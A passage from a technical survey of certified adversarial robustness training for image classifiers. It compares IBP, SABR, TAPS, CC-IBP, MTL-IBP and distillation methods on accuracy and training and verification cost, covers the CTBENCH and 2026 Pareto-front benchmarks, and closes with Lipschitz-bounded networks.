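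The same gap appears on Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255, the largest dataset tested. The five-layer network, which has 1.17 million parameters on this dataset, reached 19.73% certified accuracy with RGS, compared with 18.07% for MTL-IBP and 13.92% for IBP. At the measured speed, the RGS run took about 880 GPU-hours on A100 cards, while IBP took 2 hours 20 minutes on one L4. MTL-IBP reached 27.73% on the seven-layer network, so using a larger network with loose bounds improved certified accuracy far more than tightening the bounds on the small one.

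Recent methods still rely on intervals. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes IBP as the most successful bound for training on bounds alone, and attributes this to its smoothness and continuity. The paper's method combines interval bounds with adversarial attacks to recover some of the standard accuracy that IBP loses.

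## Bounding part of the perturbation region and verifying afterwards

Since about 2022, the leading training methods have kept interval bounds but minimised a value between the loss that an attack finds and the IBP loss. The training objective is therefore no longer a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. A stronger verifier supplies the proofs after training, and they are valid because they depend only on the final weights and the verifier. Wong and colleagues had relied on the same fact when they trained with estimated bounds and certified with exact ones.

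De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a loss expressive if a single number α between 0 and 1 moves it continuously from one end of this range to the other:

attack loss ≤ L(α) ≤ IBP loss, with L(0) = attack loss and L(1) = IBP loss

A small α gives accurate networks that are hard to verify, like those from PGD training, while a large α gives networks that can be verified with interval bounds alone but lose standard accuracy, as with IBP. The best value depends on ε and the strength of the verifier.

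### SABR: a small box around an attack

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), which applies IBP to a small box inside the perturbation region. PGD first looks for a picture with a high loss. SABR then draws a box of radius λε around that picture, where λ is between 0 and 1, and shifts the centre just enough to keep the box inside the region. The loss is

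log(1 + Σ exp(−bⱼ)), where bⱼ is the IBP bound on margin j over the small box

With λ = 1 this is IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes PGD training, so λ plays the part of α.

In the two-ReLU example from the earlier sections, the true minimum margin is 1.5, and IBP over the whole region gives a lower bound of −0.5. Suppose PGD finds the point (1, 0), where the margin is 1.5, and λ is 0.1. The box is centred at (0.9, 0) with radius 0.1. Both ReLU inputs lie between 0.7 and 1.1 in this box, so both units are always on, and IBP gives a lower bound of 1.3. If there is only one wrong class, the loss is 0.24, close to the true worst case of 0.20 and far below the 0.97 from IBP over the whole region.

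The value may fall below the worst case. If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0), both ReLUs are off, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. The margin is 3.5 throughout the box around that point, which gives a loss of only 0.03.

Shrinking the box tightens the intervals more than proportionally. A layer of weights multiplies the radii by a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the box, usually between 10 and 100 in the networks that Müller and colleagues measured, but the effect of a ReLU does depend on the size. If a ReLU's input has a midpoint of −1, a radius of 0.5 keeps the unit off, so the output has zero width. A radius of 1.5 gives an output between 0 and 0.5, and a radius of 3 gives one between 0 and 2, so doubling the radius quadruples the width. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output width grows faster than the input radius whenever negative midpoints are more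 common than positive ones, which is usual in trained networks.

SABR's milder pressure on the weights leaves more ReLUs active than IBP training does. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, an average of 35.9% of the ReLUs were active on an unmodified image after SABR training, compared with 26.2% after IBP training and 36.5% after PGD training. Interval bounds over the whole perturbation region left 3.67% of the ReLUs unstable with SABR, 1.18% with IBP and 65.5% with PGD, so a verifier has far fewer units to resolve after SABR training than after PGD training.

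Such networks need a better verifier. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ from 1 down to 0.0125 and checked each with three verifiers, which hardly differed at λ = 1. As λ fell, the share of images that intervals could certify dropped quickly, even though training had used intervals. With MN-BaB, a verifier that combines tight relaxations with branch and bound, certified accuracy rose at first and fell only when λ became very small. Linear relaxation without branch and bound lost precision more slowly than intervals, but its certified accuracy did not rise.

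### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

TAPS, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, divides the network instead of the perturbation region. As Melis and colleagues describe it, IBP propagates the whole region through the first layers, and an attack then searches the resulting box for the values that maximize the loss after the remaining layers. The errors partly cancel because IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it.

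In the earlier example with two hidden layers, the output is −2 · ReLU(4a₁ − 2a₂) + ReLU(2a₁ + a₂), with a true minimum of −33 and an interval bound of −56. Intervals put a₁ between 0 and 7 and a₂ between 0 and 18. The lowest output an attack can find within these ranges is −42, at a₁ = 7 and a₂ = 0. No input produces that combination, so −42 is still too low, but it is much closer to the true minimum than −56. An attack that starts where a₂ is more than twice a₁ ends at (0, 0) with an output of 0, which is far too high.

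A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole region.

### CC-IBP and MTL-IBP: a weighted average

De Palma and colleagues wanted to know whether such constructions were needed at all. They ran an attack and IBP separately and combined the results in three simple ways. CC-IBP (for "convex combination") averages the margins and puts the result into the cross-entropy:

mⱼ(α) = (1 − α) · (margin j at the attack point) + α · (IBP bound on margin j)

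MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") averages the losses:

loss = (1 − α) · (attack loss) + α · (IBP loss)

Exp-IBP averages their logarithms, which amounts to

loss = (attack loss)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α

In the two-ReLU example with α = 0.5, the attack margin of 1.5 and the IBP bound of −0.5 average to 0.5, so the CC-IBP loss is 0.47. The MTL-IBP loss is 0.59 and the Exp-IBP loss is 0.44. De Palma and colleagues prove that for cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is always at least as large as the other two at the same α. The difference can be large when intervals are loose. With an attack loss of 0.2, an IBP loss of 20 and α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.40, twice the attack loss, while the Exp-IBP loss is 0.21.

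MTL-IBP closely resembles Gowal and colleagues' mixture of the ordinary loss and the IBP loss, but it replaces the ordinary loss with the attack loss and keeps the weight constant instead of shifting it during the warm-up. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best α was about 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, so the interval term had very little weight. At 8/255, the best α was about 0.5 for all three losses. De Palma and colleagues connect this increase with the verifier, because branch and bound is less effective for larger perturbations and more of the network's verifiability has to come from training.

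How closely a loss approximates the true worst case is a poor guide to how well it trains, and so to which α is best, although earlier papers had assumed that closer was better. De Palma and colleagues tested this assumption on held-out CIFAR-10 images, running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin to approximate the worst-case loss. The best networks came from losses that overestimated it at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

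### Attack steps and training time

Melis and colleagues measure the work per batch in units of T, the time for an ordinary forward and backward pass. M is the number of attack steps, K the number of classes, and t the part of T taken by the first section of a TAPS network.

| Method | Time per batch | With one attack step | With eight attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | (M + 1)T | 2T | 9T |
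| IBP | 2T | 2T | 2T |
| SABR, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 3T | 10T |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | 5.6T | 19.6T |

(The TAPS figures assume ten classes and a first section that takes 80% of the computation.)

TAPS attacks the second section once for each class, so its time grows with the number of classes, as CROWN-IBP's did before loss fusion. Under the same assumptions, TAPS takes about 82T with 200 classes and one attack step. The other methods avoid this growth because they run a single attack on the loss, which covers all classes.

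De Palma and colleagues used a single attack step from a random starting point in every setting except CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where they used eight. In timings that De Palma published in 2026 for CC-IBP on an RTX 8000 card, a CIFAR-10 epoch took about 98 seconds with eight steps and 62 with one, so the eight-step epoch was only about 60% longer. The full CIFAR-10 runs took 4.4 hours at either ε, because the schedule is 160 epochs at 2/255 and 260 at 8/255. Tiny ImageNet took 14.6 hours for 160 epochs, and downscaled ImageNet took 86 hours for 80.

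### Accuracy on the three datasets

The next table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, as De Palma and colleagues collected them. ε is 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet and downscaled ImageNet. Some IBP and SABR entries come from networks twice as wide as the one used for the last three rows. De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves to get its entry for downscaled ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet | Downscaled ImageNet |
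|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.06% / 56.18% | 48.94% / 34.97% | 25.40% / 19.92% | 15.96% / 6.13% |
| SABR | 79.89% / 63.28% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 28.97% / 21.36% | 20.33% / 12.39% |
| STAPS | 79.76% / 62.98% | 52.82% / 34.65% | 28.98% / 22.16% | not reported |
| CC-IBP | 80.09% / 63.78% | 53.71% / 35.27% | 38.61% / 26.39% | 19.62% / 11.87% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% | 37.56% / 26.09% | 20.15% / 12.13% |
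| Exp-IBP | 80.61% / 61.65% | 53.97% / 35.04% | 38.71% / 26.18% | 22.73% / 13.30% |

At ε = 2/255, replacing IBP with any of these losses raises standard accuracy by about 12 points and certified accuracy by 5 to 8. At 8/255, standard accuracy still improves, but certified accuracy stays within half a point of IBP's. This fits the previous section's finding that large perturbations seem to require the restricted weights that IBP produces.

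The large lead of the last three methods on Tiny ImageNet comes mostly from tuning. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves, it reached 38.68% standard and 25.85% certified accuracy there, within a percentage point of the results from their own losses. They take this as support for their view that an adjustable balance matters more than the formula. They also chose α on the evaluation images, as most papers in this area do, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

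On downscaled ImageNet, Exp-IBP raised standard accuracy by two fifths and certified accuracy by half compared with Xu and colleagues' loss-fusion network. De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks with α of at least 0.05 because verification took too long at smaller values, though they suspected those values would give better results. De Palma later confirmed this by training CC-IBP with α = 0.005, which gave 25.94% standard and 13.69% certified accuracy.

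### Learning from a robust teacher

PGD-trained networks are more accurate than any of these, but verifiers can rarely certify them. Two methods from 2026 use such a network as the teacher in knowledge distillation. They train and freeze the teacher, then train a student network of the same design to imitate it, while an interval term keeps the student verifiable.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the two networks' features, which are the values that enter the last layer. If tᵢ is the teacher's feature i on the unmodified image, the student's loss is the CC-IBP loss plus a multiple of

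Σ max((lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)²)

The limits lᵢ and uᵢ are weighted averages of the student's feature under attack, with weight 1 − α, and its IBP limits, with weight α. Suppose the teacher's feature is 1, the student's feature under attack is 0.8 and its IBP limits are 0 and 3. With α = 0.5, the averaged limits are 0.4 and 1.9, and the penalty is 0.81. With α = 0.01, they are 0.79 and 0.82, and the penalty is 0.04, so the wide IBP interval barely affects the penalty.

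AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, compares the networks' predicted probabilities and leaves the IBP term alone:

loss = (1 − α) · Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + α · (IBP loss)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives class i on the unmodified image, and qᵢ is the student's probability on the attacked one. The sum is smallest when the student matches the teacher. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 9%, the student's target for the margin between them is log 10, or about 2.3. The usual attack loss has no such target and keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother.

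| Dataset and ε | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% | not tested |

The first two columns are averages over six runs by De Palma, and the last gives single networks. CC-Dist gained 1 to 2.5 points of standard accuracy over its own baseline, and up to about 1 point of certified accuracy. The gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is within the noise. CC-Dist needs a robust teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a student with an ordinarily trained teacher reached 62.52% certified accuracy, less than CC-IBP reached without a teacher.

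Melis and colleagues also ran AD-CERT and CC-Dist in the same software with the same teachers. On average, AD-CERT had 3.5 points higher certified accuracy and 1.7 points lower standard accuracy. The largest difference was on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where CC-Dist reached only 59.80%. De Palma had reported 64.60% for one of his own runs in that setting, so the comparison probably understates CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues say that more tuning, including a different teacher, might narrow the gap.

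Distillation adds little time to each training step, since the teacher only needs a forward pass. Training the teacher takes longer, and took De Palma 37 minutes on CIFAR-10, 9.6 hours on Tiny ImageNet and 30 hours on downscaled ImageNet. Including the teacher, CC-Dist took about 17% longer to train than CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, 70% longer on Tiny ImageNet and 40% longer on downscaled ImageNet.

### How branch and bound splits the ReLUs

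Branch and bound starts with an ordinary relaxation of the whole network. If the bound on the margin is negative, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs relaxing. The verifier computes a new bound for each case, discards the cases whose bound is positive and splits the others again. It also runs attacks during the search and stops if one finds a counterexample.

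Take the two-ReLU example with 2.5 in place of 3.5. The true minimum is 0.5, but linear relaxation gives −0.5. Splitting on z₁ gives two cases:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs zero and the second at most 2. The margin is at least 0.5, and this case is finished.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs z₁, but the second is still relaxed, and the bound remains −0.5.

The verifier therefore splits the second case on z₂. If z₂ ≥ 0, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, and if z₂ ≤ 0, it is 2.5 − z₁. Both are at least 0.5, which completes the proof with three final cases instead of all four on/off combinations. On larger networks, the method is practical only if good bounds eliminate most combinations early. Current verifiers compute these bounds with fast CROWN-style linear relaxations, adding terms for the constraints that each split imposes, and process many cases at once on a graphics card.

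Most images never reach branch and bound. Melis and colleagues first discard the images that the network misclassifies, then those for which an attack succeeds. They try intervals on the rest, then CROWN, then a more precise version of CROWN, before starting branch and bound, which may run for 400 seconds within a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. An image still undecided at the limit counts as uncertified, so certified accuracy depends partly on the time limit. De Palma allowed 600 seconds per image, compared with 1,800 in the 2023 experiments.

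### Verification time

These are De Palma's timings, converted to hours on a single RTX 8000. The CC-Dist training times include the teacher.

| Dataset and ε | CC-IBP, training | CC-IBP, verification | CC-Dist, training | CC-Dist, verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4.4 | 19.7 | 5.1 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 14.6 | 44.7 | 24.7 | 77.2 |
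| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 86.0 | 216.5 | 119.9 | 336.1 |

The accuracies cover the full evaluation sets, which have 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and 50,000 for downscaled ImageNet. The verification times are extrapolated from the first 500 images, which are not always typical. On downscaled ImageNet, one CC-Dist network had a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 images and 13.96% on the full set. Even so, De Palma reports that the longest verification run, on downscaled ImageNet, took roughly 12 days, close to the table's estimate of 14 days.

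Much of this time is probably spent on images for which the verifier never reaches an answer. The same network withstood a strong suite of attacks on 17.87% of the images, which leaves almost 2,000 that were neither certified nor successfully attacked. At 600 seconds each, these would take about 13.6 days, roughly as long as the entire run. A shorter time limit would therefore save a great deal of time and lose only the certificates that the verifier finds late.

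In the worst case, verification time grows exponentially with the size of the network. None of these experiments enlarges one network while keeping everything else fixed, so the closest evidence is a comparison across datasets, for which De Palma used nearly the same seven-layer design. Dividing the CC-IBP verification times by the number of correctly classified images gives about 9 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 39 on Tiny ImageNet and 60 on downscaled ImageNet. Larger images make the network's layers larger, and more classes add margins to check.

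Training affects verification at least as much as size does. On CIFAR-10, verification takes only about 1 second at 8/255, although the perturbation region is larger than at 2/255, because CC-IBP uses α = 0.5 instead of 0.01 and interval bounds can therefore verify many more of the images. The PGD-trained teachers are much harder to verify. Within the same time limit, the verifier certified none of the first 500 images for the teacher at 8/255 and 1.2% for the teacher at 2/255.

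### Whether the total cost fell

The total GPU time for training and verification has fallen since the linear-relaxation methods of 2019 and 2020. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP took about 100 GPU-hours to train and certified about 54% of the test images. CC-IBP certifies 63.5% after 24 GPU-hours, four fifths of them for verification. On downscaled ImageNet, Xu and colleagues' run probably took around 50 GPU-days on older GPUs, while CC-IBP takes under 13, including nine for verification.

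The total time is higher than with the short IBP schedules of 2021, and most of the increase is in verification. Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run takes 2.6 GPU-hours, and verifying the test set with intervals then takes almost no time. At 2/255, roughly 20 extra hours raise certified accuracy by more than ten points and standard accuracy by about 13. At 8/255, the total more than doubles to about 6 hours, and the improvement is mainly in standard accuracy.

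Tuning α multiplies the verification time, because the best value depends on what the verifier can prove and each candidate value produces a separate network to verify. Melis and colleagues therefore kept tuning to a minimum and judged most candidates by measures that are faster to compute, such as the share of unstable ReLUs and the share of images that could be certified with interval bounds. Verification on part of an A100 GPU took them 72 hours for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 43 hours for Tiny ImageNet, compared with 7 and 25 hours for training.

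A test set also has to be verified only once, whereas a system that needs a certificate for every new image has to run the verifier on each one. For an IBP-trained network, this takes about as long as two predictions. With branch and bound, it can take ten minutes for a single image, and De Palma acknowledges that this rules out certifying individual inputs in real time.

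## How much of the gap to ordinary training remains

An epoch of certified training now takes two to three times as long as an epoch of ordinary training, and about as long as an epoch of PGD training. The gap in accuracy is much wider. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best certified networks correctly classify little more than half of the unmodified test images, compared with 91% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. Image size is also still a limit, since no one appears to have used a convex-relaxation method to train on ImageNet at full resolution.

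### Training time

The table lists the main methods and the number of vectors each passes through the network per training image. Times are for CIFAR-10 unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Vectors per image | Growth of the computation | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Hardware | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | with network size | 30 | varies | RTX 2080 Ti | full ImageNet |
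| PGD training, ten steps | 11 | with network size and steps | 74 | 30 | RTX 8000 | full ImageNet |
| Convex outer polytope, exact | 784 or more (MNIST) | with the square of network size | 180 (MNIST) | 100 | Titan X | SVHN |
| Random projections | about 50 per layer | with network size | 466 to 2,157 | 60 | up to four GPUs | Tiny ImageNet, 32×32 crops |
| IBP | 2 | with network size | 55 | 3,200 in 2018, 160 in 2021 | RTX 2080 Ti | downscaled ImageNet |
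| CROWN-IBP | 2, plus 1 per wrong class | with network size and classes | 114 | 3,200 | RTX 2080 Ti | CIFAR-10 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 3 | with network size | 79 | 2,000 | RTX 2080 Ti | downscaled ImageNet |
| CC-IBP | 2, plus 1 per attack step | with network size and steps | 62 (one step), 98 (eight steps) | 260, 160 | RTX 8000 | downscaled ImageNet |

Only the timings for ordinary training, IBP and loss fusion are directly comparable, because Shi and colleagues measured all three on the same network and GPU. IBP took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training, and loss fusion took 2.6 times as long. The CROWN-IBP figure is an average over a whole run on a similar network, including the faster epochs after the warm-up. The times for the exact method and for random projections come from other networks and older hardware, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

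The short IBP schedule of 2021 took 2.6 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training for the same 160 epochs would take 1.3 hours at 30 seconds per epoch. IBP therefore takes about twice as long as ordinary training, while the first convex-relaxation method took about a hundred times as long.

PGD training is a more natural comparison for methods that add an attack, because it also aims at robustness. De Palma timed both on an RTX 8000, since his distillation method needs a PGD-trained teacher. Dividing his running times by the number of epochs gives the following times per epoch.

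| Dataset and ε | Seconds per epoch, PGD | Seconds per epoch, CC-IBP | Epochs, PGD | Epochs, CC-IBP | Total time, CC-IBP relative to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 74 | 98 | 30 | 160 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74 | 62 | 30 | 260 | 7.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 347 | 328 | 100 | 160 | 1.5 |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 3,630 | 3,869 | 30 | 80 | 2.8 |

An epoch takes about the same time with either method. Most of the remaining difference comes from the schedules, because CC-IBP spends 20 to 80 epochs raising ε and then needs more epochs at the full value. De Palma chose the teachers' schedules to benefit the students, so the ratios could be different for PGD networks that are not trained to be teachers.

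CC-IBP uses one attack step in the last three rows while PGD training uses ten, so its advantage is smaller than expected from the number of passes through the network. On CIFAR-10, going from one attack step to eight adds only 36 seconds to a CC-IBP epoch, or about five seconds per step. Most of the epoch must therefore go into the interval bounds and the rest of the training step, which may explain the smaller advantage.

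Kaulen and colleagues ran another controlled comparison, tuning four methods on H100 cards with the same number of training runs for each. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the full search took 96 hours with IBP, 227 with SABR, 237 with MTL-IBP and 318 with CROWN-IBP without loss fusion. On Tiny ImageNet, it took 758 hours with IBP and about twice as long with each of the others. These times include a quick verification of every network. Adding an attack or a linear bound to IBP therefore doubles or triples the training time.

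### CTBENCH: the same conditions for every method

Comparing the methods' accuracy is harder than comparing their speed, because researchers tuned their own methods and usually copied rivals' results from earlier papers. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to compare the methods fairly. They trained every method on the same seven-layer network with one library, verified the results with the same branch-and-bound program, and systematically tuned each method's settings.

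CTBENCH also corrected two faults in how existing code handled batch normalisation. When a batch was too large for memory and had to be split, some programs normalised each part with its own statistics, which made the larger batch pointless. Others ran the attack with long-run averages but computed the loss on unmodified images with the current batch's statistics, so the two parts of the loss came from slightly different networks. CTBENCH uses the full current batch's statistics throughout.

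Many published settings also overfit, so Mao and colleagues strengthened the penalty on large weights until accuracy on training and validation images roughly matched. For methods such as MTL-IBP, they also averaged the weights over the later part of training.

Nearly every method did better in CTBENCH than in its published results, and the older methods often improved more. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published certified accuracies were 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best later method. In CTBENCH they were 93.80% and 93.95%, so the lead shrank from 0.52 points to 0.15. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 0.47 points to 0.13 at ε = 8/255, and from 10.4 points to a still large 8.4 at ε = 2/255.

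### Comparing whole trade-offs

Kaulen and colleagues object that CTBENCH still reports only one setting per method, which often gives up standard accuracy to gain certified accuracy. If one method reaches 80% standard and 63% certified accuracy and another reaches 78% and 64%, neither is better on both measures, and a different setting of either method might reverse which one leads on each. They therefore looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results that no other setting of the same method beats on both measures.

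Each method had three searches of 100 training runs on each dataset. A statistical model predicted standard and certified accuracy from the settings tried so far and selected the next setting to try. The searches varied the optimiser, learning rate, warm-up length, training ε, attack strength and loss weights. They used fast incomplete bounds in place of certified accuracy. A complete verifier then checked the settings on the Pareto front, except where several had nearly identical results.

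The next table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy for the original publications, CTBENCH, and one setting from each of the 2026 fronts.

| Method and dataset | Original | CTBENCH | 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| SABR, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
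| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| IBP, Tiny ImageNet | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP, Tiny ImageNet | 25.62% / 17.93% | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR, Tiny ImageNet | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP, Tiny ImageNet | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

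SABR's results changed most in the 2026 search. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR had trailed MTL-IBP by about seven points of certified accuracy in CTBENCH. After the search, the gap was less than two points, and SABR had slightly higher standard accuracy. At small ε, SABR now looks like the better choice for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods contribute to the joint front, and plain IBP is among the best when standard accuracy matters more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large ε has stalled.

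In the 2026 search, CROWN-IBP at ε = 2/255 gained almost four points of certified accuracy and nearly nine of standard accuracy over CTBENCH. Part of the gain may come from the bound rather than tuning, because CTBENCH used loss fusion and the search did not on CIFAR-10. The best settings at 2/255 also kept substantial weight on the linear-relaxation bound at the end of the warm-up, while at 8/255 that weight had to fall almost to zero. This agrees with earlier evidence that tighter bounds help at small ε and hurt at large ε.

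The 2026 search also brought back the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss that Gowal and colleagues had used. Later IBP and CROWN-IBP recipes had dropped it and used the certified loss alone, but in the search it was among the most important settings for both methods.

Verifying the MTL-IBP and SABR fronts found by the searches on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 and 1,585 hours, respectively, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 and 227 hours and gave largely the same fronts. This is a six- to sevenfold reduction, somewhat less than the more than tenfold reduction that Kaulen and colleagues report.

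### The accuracy still lost

The first three rows of the next table combine CTBENCH's results for ordinary and PGD training with the MTL-IBP settings from the 2026 search. Neither covered downscaled ImageNet, so for that dataset the ordinary network is Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet, and the other figures come from De Palma's PGD-trained teacher and his distillation method, CC-Dist.

| Dataset and ε | Standard, ordinary training | Standard, PGD | Under attack, PGD | Standard, certified training | Certified accuracy |
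|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 35.93% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 33.16% | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 51.16% | 40.30% | 25.34% | 28.62% | 14.12% |

Certified training lowers standard accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, by 37 points at 8/255 and by 8 points on Tiny ImageNet. On downscaled ImageNet, the certified network is 23 points less accurate than the ordinarily trained one, but the two have different architectures. It is 12 points less accurate than the PGD-trained network, which has the same architecture.

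Certified training compares better with PGD training on robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, the certified network is provably robust on 30.67% of the images, while the PGD-trained network withstands a strong attack on 33.16% but has no usable proof. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two figures are almost equal, although EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training that Mao and colleagues also tested, reached 42.48% under attack. On downscaled ImageNet, the certified network is still far behind.

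Better verifiers could not recover much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP's accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound on what any verifier can certify, exceeded its certified accuracy by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 0.8 points on Tiny ImageNet. Most of the uncertified images are misclassified or have known adversarial examples, so further gains have to come from training.

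The true gap is probably somewhat larger than the table shows, because researchers usually tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search at 2/255 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, every resulting front was worse on the test set than the one tuned on it directly. If the networks also trained on fewer images, that may explain some of the drop. Results also varied between random seeds, with a standard deviation of up to half a point, so many of the differences between recent methods are too small to mean much.

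The benchmark network is also weak by ordinary standards, reaching only 48% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet even without any robustness requirement. Using PGD training, De Palma obtained 50.90% with an 18-layer residual network, compared with 47.18% for the seven-layer one. Measuring the loss on a single small architecture therefore leaves out the accuracy lost by choosing that architecture.

### Network and image size

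The largest images in published convex-relaxation results are 64×64 pixels, from downscaled ImageNet, and De Palma's collection of the best results includes no larger images. The usual seven-layer network has about 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10, while Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet for downscaled ImageNet had 1.8 million hidden units.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that IBP and convex relaxation both need too much time and memory to be feasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data. The measurements support this for tight relaxations, but the claim seems too strong for IBP. A full-resolution image has 12.25 times as many pixels as a downscaled one. If training time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, a CC-IBP epoch on full ImageNet would take about 13 hours on one RTX 8000, and 80 epochs would take about six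 weeks. Eight such cards could finish in under a week if the batches fit in memory, so training time alone no longer rules out the experiment.

The low accuracy it would probably reach is a better explanation for its absence. On 64×64-pixel images with the smallest customary ε, certified training already loses more than a quarter of the standard accuracy of PGD training. At full resolution, the interval bounds have to cover many more inputs, and the trained network still has to be verified, which took days on the smaller images.

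Simply using a larger network has not closed the gap. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search at 2/255 on shallower, deeper, narrower and wider versions of the seven-layer network. The wide version did very well, but more than half of the best SABR results came from the standard one, and even the five-layer network contributed a few points to the fronts. They shortened the verification limit to 300 seconds for this test, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

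De Palma also trained the 18-layer residual network with CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its standard accuracy was 74.01%, more than seven points below the seven-layer network's, although the same architecture does better under PGD training on Tiny ImageNet.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Two other kinds of certificate have reached full-resolution ImageNet, and neither follows intervals or relaxed ReLUs through the network. The first limits how fast the network's output can change. If a margin changes by at most K times the size of the change to the image, K is a Lipschitz constant of that margin. For example, if K is 2 and the margin on a test image is 0.5, no change smaller than 0.25 can bring the margin to zero.

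K depends only on the weights, so it is computed once for a trained network, and each certificate then takes a single ordinary prediction. One simple way to obtain K is to multiply together the largest stretching factor of each layer. Like interval widths, this product can be far too large, so the network has to be designed or trained to keep it close to the true value. Some versions add an extra output that scores highest whenever the margin is too small to certify, which lets the network abstain.

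Residual networks make the product especially loose. Suppose a block outputs x + F(x), where F(x) = −0.5x. The block halves its input, but adding the separate factors for x and F(x) gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. In 2023, Hu and colleagues introduced LiResNet, in which F is linear and the activation function comes after the sum. This lets the program bound x + F(x) as one linear map and keep the cancellation. With this design, they certified about 35% of full-resolution ImageNet test images against changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 36/255.

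Lipschitz bounds also exist for the ℓ∞ norm, which allows a direct comparison with convex relaxation. SortNet is a network built so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. The difference between two outputs can then change by at most 2ε, and any image with a margin above 2ε is certified. De Palma lists its results next to his own:

| Dataset and ε | Standard / certified, SortNet | Standard / certified, CC-Dist |
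|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% / 56.94% | 81.55% / 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% / 40.39% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
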